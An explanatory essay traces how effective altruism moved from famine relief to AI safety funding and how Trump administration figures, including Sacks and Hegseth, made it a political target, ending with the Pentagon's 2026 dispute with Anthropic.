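# How the Trump administration made effective altruism its opponent in the AI debate, 2023 to 2026

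## What effective altruism is and how it came to work on AI

In mid-September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement, by name. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Leading figures in AI had just called for slower development, and President Trump had responded that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. Effective altruism became part of the dispute because, as Scribner wrote in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), it has helped shape and fund parts of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The movement grew out of an argument about famine and took an interest in AI only later.

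### The drowning child

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Most effective altruists trace their ideas back to this essay, according to *Getting Good* (Levov 2026), a report from one of the movement's conferences.

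Singer imagines someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but nobody would think that a reason to leave the child there. Singer concludes from the case that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He argues that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger in Bengal has as strong a claim to help as a neighbor's child. He also argues that people still have to give when millions of others could and don't, just as the walker would still have to save the child if other bystanders did nothing. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and it is wrong to spend the money on clothes one doesn't need.

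Singer's argument also assumes that a check to a distant charity will help, though the donor does not know this in the way the walker knows that wading in will work. Singer addresses the difference in a sentence or two of the full text, which Giving What We Can reprints in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. He says that relief organizations' expert observers can direct aid to Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could get it to someone on the same block. For a long time, donors had little to check this factual claim against.

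A group of friends in the finance industry tried to find out which charities did the most with a donation, but the charities often could not tell them. Two of the friends left their jobs and in 2007 started GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how many lives a program saves or improves per dollar. Donors might otherwise have looked only at a program's administrative costs. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. Its members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for life. Giving What We Can reports 11,207 such pledgers and more than $500 million in donations on its page *We’re a global community giving part of our income*.

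In December 2011, seventeen people voted to call the umbrella organization for their existing projects the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) later proposed defining the term as using evidence and careful reasoning to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then acting on the answer. He provisionally took "good" to mean well-being, with everyone's counting equally.

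This definition deliberately leaves out Singer's duty. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% did not want the definition to require any sacrifice. Giving What We Can had also found that more people took its pledge when it presented giving as an opportunity rather than an obligation. The definition doesn't specify any causes either, so effective altruists should fund whatever the evidence favors, whether that is mosquito nets or something much stranger.

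### What a life costs

GiveWell estimates that donors have given around $1.4 billion to its current top charities, and that this money will save over 340,000 lives. That works out to about $4,100 per life.

One grant gives an idea of what lies under such an average. In March 2024 GiveWell approved about $9 million for malaria medicine in Borno State, Nigeria. At $5.99 a child, the money covers a full course for roughly 1.5 million children, and GiveWell's model put the cost at $3,549 per life saved. In other words, about one child in 590 who gets the medicine would have died without it. (On a page it updated in October 2026, GiveWell (2019) gives larger totals, over $3.5 billion directed and over 430,000 deaths averted. Those two figures cover different years and programs, so dividing one by the other would tell us nothing.)

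Estimates like these can be wrong. Giving What We Can had to lower its opinion of deworming pills in 2012, after reviewers found serious errors in the figures behind its original estimate, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a study based on interviews and documents. A leading deworming charity lost its place among GiveWell's top recommendations in 2022. But people could check these estimates for mistakes because they rested on trials, death rates and spreadsheet calculations.

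Suppose a hypothetical $10 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. A millionth of the roughly 8 billion people alive is 8,000, so the grant saves 8,000 lives "in expectation", meaning on average over a great many such grants. Any single grant will almost certainly save nobody, though very rarely one will save everybody. The average comes to $1,250 a life, less than a third of the GiveWell figure, without counting anyone not yet born.

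The trouble is the one in a million. It is a guess, and the answer moves in exact proportion to it.

| Assumed cut in extinction risk from $10 million | Expected lives saved, people alive today | Cost per life | Cost per life if a trillion future people also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 | about $10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $12,500 | about $99 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $1.25 million | about $9,900 |

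When only people now alive are counted, the grant does better than GiveWell's charities if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 3.3 million. Nobody knows how to tell whether a research project meets that threshold. MacAskill himself gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of something that no randomized trial can measure. Adding a trillion future people lowers the threshold to about one in 415 million, which is even further from anything a person could check. If the calculation includes enough future people, almost any guess about how much the grant lowers the risk makes it look better than the charities.

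Some effective altruists are themselves uneasy about this. One donor told Taillandier and colleagues that malaria charities probably did not have the highest expected value, but that the large values on the longtermist side were "kind of like magic numbers". The table also leaves out the possibility that a grant makes things worse, in which case the number should be negative.

Still, a donor who ignores extinction because nobody can measure it is in effect treating the grant's benefit as zero, which is also a guess. MacAskill holds that careful argument and theoretical models count as evidence where trials are impossible. This seems right, and it is a reason to think about extinction and perhaps spend some money on it. But it doesn't justify comparing $1,250 with $4,100 as though they were the same kind of number.

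### Longtermism and the move into AI

The last column of the table involves longtermism, the view that protecting future generations, including very distant ones, is a leading moral priority. MacAskill defended it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Longtermists argue that if people count equally wherever they live, they should also count equally whenever they live, and that vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now. On this view, preventing an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, takes priority over nearly everything else.

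The worked example shows that concern about extinction does not depend on longtermism, since extinction could kill the 8 billion people alive today. Longtermism gives people reason to take even smaller probabilities of extinction seriously.

Effective altruists had another reason for looking at AI. They usually rank causes by how large a problem is, how much progress is possible and how few others are working on it. Governments and large foundations were already fighting malaria, but in the early 2010s hardly anyone worked on the danger that a future AI system might escape human control, so an extra dollar or researcher could plausibly make more difference there. The ideas about this danger came largely from outside the charity world. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* traces them to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studied threats to humanity, and to the Machine Intelligence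 Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which had done early research on the long-term effects of AI.

Many of the movement's organizations turned from global poverty toward AI risk. Taillandier and colleagues note that critics see this as a departure from the movement's commitment to evidence, and one of their interviewees partly agreed. Trials were expensive and often found "barely any difference", this person said, and people had "gotten tired of that level of rigour". This was only one of many interviewees, but the account suggests that the movement turned to AI partly out of fatigue. Timnit Gebru, who leads a research institute on AI ethics, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, blamed a few large funders, who in his view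 favor, knowingly or not, the ideas they already like.

The movement's career advice service, 80,000 Hours, treats choosing a job as seriously as choosing a charity, and many effective altruists also went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the *Fortune* article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), they did so because they believed AI could do humanity both great good and great harm.

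Effective altruists still fund the older causes. Of the money that Giving What We Can's pledgers gave in 2025, 48% went to global health and well-being, 12% to animal welfare and 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

### Open Philanthropy and its bet on OpenAI

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, began as a side project at GiveWell. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, their meeting led to a collaboration called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell continued to recommend proven health charities to ordinary donors, while GiveWell Labs could consider any cause, and by 2013 it was looking into global catastrophic risks. The project became Open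 Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. By mid-2025 it had directed over $4 billion across all its causes, and that November it took the name Coefficient Giving.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its best-known AI grant, which gave $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, the company that now leads the AI race. Open Philanthropy published the amount and its reasons at the time, so Scribner didn't need to write that it "reportedly" made the donation.

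OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support for the whole organization and a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's executive director and a co-founder of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and the say it would give Karnofsky in safety and governance. It reasoned that if AI that could transform the world arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It wrote that it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". The reasoning is the same as in the $10 million example, but this grant was three times as large and Open Philanthropy did not state a probability.

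The same announcement disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic.

The OpenAI grant was unusually large for the field. In October 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the problem for much longer, received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant exceeded all of the funder's earlier AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money itself mattered little and that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI.

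OpenAI became as important as Open Philanthropy had thought it might, but it is much harder to say whether the grant made AI any safer. Karnofsky later acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. If they are right, $30 million from the movement's main funder helped speed up the technology the movement was worried about. That would be awkward both for the movement and for anyone who thinks effective altruists have only ever tried to hold AI back.

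In July 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, made a far larger commitment to the movement's oldest cause. It raised its planned support for GiveWell's health programs that year from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Its main reason was that it expected more money from donors later. It added that transformative AI, if all went well, might make the world so much richer that later donations would be less needed, which was another reason to save lives now.

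### The collapse of FTX

For a few years, Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's second very rich patron. He met MacAskill over lunch in 2012. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account by a philosopher who once moved in the same circles, dates the start of the movement's failings to that meeting. Bankman-Fried took up "earning to give", the idea that people with a talent for making money should make as much as they can and donate it. He said he had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, for this purpose.

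When MIT Technology Review profiled the movement a month before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried still planned to give away up to $1 billion in 2022. By June of that year, his FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, some for AI research. He had also backed a political action committee that spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who ran on preparing for pandemics and other disasters and lost in the primary.

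FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers could not withdraw their deposits because billions of dollars had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A year later a jury in New York convicted him of fraud.

The movement lost a great deal of money and suffered even greater damage to its reputation. Critics have argued ever since that its ideas could lead to such a crime, because a person who cares only about the total good he does might justify using other people's savings for a good enough cause. MacAskill's 2019 definition does not support that reasoning, since he wrote that effective altruism should not commit anyone to maximizing the good where doing so would violate someone's rights. But a sentence in an academic chapter is weak protection against a donor whom everyone wants to believe in. The fraud counts against the judgment of people who say they are good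 at weighing evidence and who let Bankman-Fried become their standard-bearer, though it has no bearing on whether mosquito nets work or whether advanced AI is dangerous.

The story was still in the news four years later, in November 2026. Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) explained the movement to viewers of *The Altruists*, a new Netflix series about Bankman-Fried. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported an uproar over Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement that had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, for its administrative staff.

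### Who the effective altruists are

Forlini describes the movement as 70% left-leaning, 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. These figures come from a 2024 survey, and all four match its results. Only 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the right, while 11.9% placed themselves in the center and 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The left-leaning group had shifted somewhat toward the center-left since 2022. A quarter of respondents were vegan. These results help explain why Forlini calls the movement a textbook political target for Trump.

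However, these percentages cover only the 2,078 people who took part. The researchers who ran the survey say that nobody knows the movement's true composition, and they suspect that less committed members are underrepresented. Someone who gives to a malaria charity every December but never reads the movement's online forum probably isn't in the data.

The larger difficulty is deciding whom the label covers. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told Fox News in September 2026 that effective altruism and the push for AI safety come from one "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". This conflates a movement, a line of work and a prediction. An effective altruist tries to do the most good by the method described above, and may have no opinion about AI. AI safety is a line of work, and an engineer who tests whether a chatbot will help a hacker is doing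 it whatever she thinks about charity. People who predict that AI will bring catastrophe need not work in AI safety or be effective altruists.

Forlini reports that many effective altruists go into AI safety because they think the technology has a good chance of destroying humanity. But Olvera writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members of the movement, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

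A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want to spend money on preventing it, because in the example of the $10 million grant, a one-in-a-million change was enough to justify the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017, on the page announcing the OpenAI grant, that it expected progress in AI to be good for society at large. Elon Musk, by contrast, has warned about AI for years without belonging to the movement in any strict sense, and in 2022 MacAskill worried that people were confusing his philosophy with Musk's worldview.

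## From a Washington lobbying story to the "Doomer Industrial Complex", 2023 to 2025

Emil Michael's attack on effective altruism in September 2026 repeated parts of a story that began almost three years earlier, under President Biden. Most of the people who first told it wanted tougher rules for AI companies. In October 2023 Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" by Brendan Bordelon, who covers the technology industry's lobbying. It was the first article in a series listed in the LessWrong post *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. Semafor noted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Politico was also tracking the movement's influence in Britain.

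### Fellows in Congress and grants to RAND

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find posts for a year or two, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such people while they work for the government, so a senator can get an AI expert without spending the office's budget.

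Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI rules, and his three main allies on the subject each had one of these fellows, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring AI companies to get a license, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, a think tank that has advised the government since the 1940s. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a commentary that quotes Bordelon at length, reports that RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he chose. Matheny had earlier overseen policy on technology and national security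 in the Biden White House, and that September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees Anthropic.

That same April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, was circulating a plan to license advanced AI systems. He wrote in an email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet.

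Lazzaro described the whole operation as covert. That fits Alstott's email but doesn't fit the fellowships very well, because Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

### The first critics

The critics in Bordelon's story complained that worry about human extinction was taking attention from harm that AI was already doing, for example when facial recognition software misidentified Black people. They also objected to licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought it would lock in the advantages of a few leading firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy's donors.

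The second complaint is that the fixed costs of licensing would weigh most on small companies. Suppose a license costs $5 million in tests and lawyers' fees. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the license, but a startup with $10 million would spend half. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that licensing would hit the largest firms hardest. Naked Capitalism called this "patent nonsense", and it is if every company needs a license. But Levine could be right about a rule that applies only to the biggest models or the richest companies, so the effect depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold.

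Naked Capitalism, a blog generally hostile to big finance and big technology companies, also offered a motive. An unnamed "surveillance state insider" claimed that investors had realized anyone with enough computing power could build AI, so they were stirring up panic to get governments to restrict the technology to "safe hands", meaning their own. The claim has no other source. The dates also count against it, because Open Philanthropy was already paying for work on AI risk in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no market to protect.

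Lazzaro treated Open Philanthropy as part of Silicon Valley and discussed it alongside the industry's ordinary lobbying. In 2022 the federal lobbying bills of five technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) came to almost $69 million. So in 2023 the usual accusation was that effective altruists were helping AI companies get the rules they wanted.

### The story moves to the right

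The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Bordelon's article and called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". Ted Cruz, then the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the subject in September 2024. In a letter to Matheny, he asked what part RAND had played in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He presented the order as a second attempt at what he called the administration's censorship of social media, and referred to "woke AI 'safety' standards".

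Cruz had good evidence about RAND's role. In December 2023 Bordelon had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. A RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. But Cruz pointed out that all six proposals Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September appeared in the order. That alone would not prove authorship, since other people had similar ideas, but together with the drafts it makes RAND's influence hard to doubt.

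Cruz was careless elsewhere in the letter. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, not the other way around. He wrote that it had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk, although by Politico's account nearly two thirds of the money was for biosecurity. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it. But the reporting rule for general-purpose models started at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

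### Speed as policy

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also said that when a massive incumbent requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Raji had raised much the same question in 2023, though she wanted the government to regulate AI's present harms and Vance wanted it to regulate less.

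David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, was by then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes the administration's approach, describes him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as partners in deregulation who worked together on the AI Action Plan. In the plan, published in July 2025, the White House treated AI as a race that America had to win and told agencies to look for rules that stood in the way. It also called for research into how AI systems work internally and for tests of the national security risks of the most powerful models, both of which many people in AI safety wanted. At this point, the administration supported at least some AI safety work.

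In September 2025 Fox News Digital called Matheny a "doomsayer" who had carried effective altruism's ideals into the Biden White House, and it again raised RAND's part in the 2023 order. A RAND spokesperson answered that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Matheny himself may have had no role while his staff were writing drafts. But he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

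### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his hope and fear about the systems his company was building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage, for instance to burden smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Anthropic's far more serious dispute with the Pentagon came some months later.

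The state law that best fits the charge is California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and the governor had signed two weeks earlier. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to this exemption when he answered the criticism a week later. A firm that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to ask for such an exemption, because in the example of the $5 million license, the startup with $10 million in revenue would pay nothing and the large company would pay the full fee.

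The exemption doesn't rule out a subtler kind of capture. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one changed little for it, while a large rival with looser practices had to change them. A company can sincerely believe that a rule is good for the public and also notice that it benefits from the rule. But this is an advantage over Meta or xAI, and Sacks's complaint was about the effect on startups.

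### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks widened the charge from one company to a whole network of donors and nonprofits, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his argument in Fortune. It goes roughly like this:

1. Hundreds of groups call for strict regulation of advanced AI, or for a halt to it.
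2. Much of their money comes from a few donors close to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and, before his conviction, Sam Bankman-Fried.
3. Together these donors have put in more than $1 billion.
4. Only 39% of Americans think AI does more good than harm, against 83% of people in China.
5. So the "propaganda money" has turned Americans against AI, and their distrust is not organic.

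The first three steps come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and committed opponent of the movement who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argued that the movement's founders used global poverty from the start as a lure to draw recruits to AI. Some of what she found is embarrassing. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only insofar as it brought people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

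She is less fair to MacAskill. In 2012 he wrote that if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, preventing it matters far more than relieving poverty, and added that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. Weiss-Blatt quotes the condition in the middle of her article but drops it at the end, where she uses the remark as proof that the founders planned to mislead donors "from day one".

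### What the billion dollars counts

Weiss-Blatt published her first total in December 2023, in the Techdirt article *2023*. She put the movement's funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014, using the organizations' websites and two public databases of grants. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker within the movement.

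In a post on X, saved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, had both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Adding that sum, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which is where the phrase "over $1 billion" comes from.

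A single entry, the $665 million, therefore makes up 57% of the smaller tally. It came very largely from one gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021. The figure is what the institute received, not what it has spent on AI, and the institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. A total meant to show how much propaganda Americans have been exposed to shouldn't combine grants paid out over a decade with money that one nonprofit took in.

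The half-billion figure is more reliable, but it covers everything under the heading of existential risk from AI, including technical research, so it isn't a propaganda budget either. Five neighboring entries in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest the mix. They total about $2.3 million, two thirds of which went to Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Smaller amounts went to a university lab and to training camps for future researchers. Only one grant, for $461,069, was clearly for policy work, and it included a fellowship in European technology policy. Five grants are far too few to estimate the share that went to policy, and neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt gave a figure for it.

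Half a billion dollars over ten years is $50 million a year for research, training and advocacy together. The five technology companies spent more than that on federal lobbying in 2022, although they lobbied on taxes and antitrust law as well as AI.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the half billion on different grounds, saying it could have saved 100,000 lives if it had been spent fighting malaria. An effective altruist could reasonably worry about that, but his objection has nothing to do with whether anyone manufactured the public's fear.

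### Did the money create the distrust?

If all the figures were right, they might explain why extinction gets so much attention in Washington and in the press, but they wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary, because people also spend money on warning about real dangers. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg, saying that a worry isn't wrong just because some rich people share it. If having rich backers discredited an opinion, it would discredit Sacks's too, since venture capitalists have a great deal of money invested in AI.

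Sacks could set aside whether the fears are true and claim only that the donors caused the public's distrust. Adelstein answered that most people's worries are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Polls would have to settle whether he is right. If he is, Weiss-Blatt's method weakens Sacks's claim further, because her half billion explicitly excludes money for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. The donors would have spent that money on a different fear from the ones most people have.

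The comparison with China is also weak. In the 2024 Ipsos survey that contains Sacks's two figures, only 36% of people in the Netherlands thought AI did more good than harm, a result that a theory about American nonprofits would also have to explain.

For about a decade, the donors mostly paid for work aimed at elite institutions, such as AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They only recently began paying online influencers to reach ordinary people. One group that has tried this, ControlAI, got just over 8,000 views in total for everything it posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million, so money can buy an audience. But the paid outreach came too late to account for much of the distrust Sacks was complaining about that year.

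Weiss-Blatt herself describes an exception to step two. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area with four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, has some of the most alarming slogans in the debate. In December 2025, in a post on her page *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she described it as a grassroots group without the billionaires' funding. The group had already said the same about its finances on social media.

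Open Philanthropy gave a bland reply to Sacks. A spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that it also posed "some unprecedented risks", a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum. The reply addressed the suggestion that the funder hates technology, but not the question of how much influence one funder should have.

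### A better version of the charge

Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had limited it to Washington and the press and left out the public. One couple's money dominated the field. Techdirt reported that Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Money doesn't explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement. Afterward Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave Sacks a very useful quotation when he declared that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate".

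The movement's donors also pay journalists. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two other funders support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of fellows at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and other outlets. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that some fellows went on to write about the risks that worry the donors.

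Moskovitz had a financial interest too. The Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that his stake in Anthropic had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. While Open Philanthropy was funding people who helped to write AI rules, its main donor owned part of a company that those rules would cover. There is no evidence that this changed any of its grants, but a public official in the same position would have had to sell the shares or step aside.

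By 2025 Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, which weakens the idea of a left-wing plot. One of the Republicans, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists want to limit China's access to such chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

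Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen fellows for their views, and that the offices decide what the fellows work on. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI and whose own hiring drew the same criticism, pointed out that Trump had also used the 1970 law to bring in AI experts.

Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, defended the funder on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that its AI staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies, that its grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes worked for opposing policies, and that it had given far more to global health than to AI.

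These replies address the accusation that somebody was giving orders. But a donor can influence policy without giving orders, by paying a few dozen people who think a certain problem is important and placing them where officials will ask their advice. These people may disagree about licensing and still agree that advanced AI deserves more of a senator's time than facial recognition does. Raji and others objected to this kind of influence in 2023, and as far as I can see, nobody at Open Philanthropy or Horizon really answered them.

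The same worry applies to the other side, which was spending heavily by late 2025. A political action committee called Leading the Future was backing candidates from both parties, and an allied group, Build American AI, had launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy to replace differing state laws. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC list of the committee's contributors, which included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman was helping to fund an effort to stop states from writing AI rules, two years after critics had expected OpenAI to profit from rules brought about by fear of AI.

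## The Pentagon dispute and the split among conservatives, January to August 2026

On February 27, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on X an order cutting Anthropic off from military work. In it, he accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". His complaint was about a clause in a contract, whereas David Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous autumn of stirring up fear for commercial gain.

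### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always forbidden using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human deciding that it should.

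That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memo ordering similar wording in every AI contract. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judging by the emails in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the talks stayed polite for months.

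Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an official who reads one stranger's public posts breaks no law. A model could read everyone's posts and compile a file on each person, and it isn't obvious that the law would treat this differently.

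The department answered that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, objected to how exceptions would work. He later declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a military planner would understandably hate having to phone a software company in the middle of an attack.

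Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a status Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to call a company a danger if its product is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

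### Hegseth's statement

President Trump acted first, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. On Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He didn't mention effective altruism.

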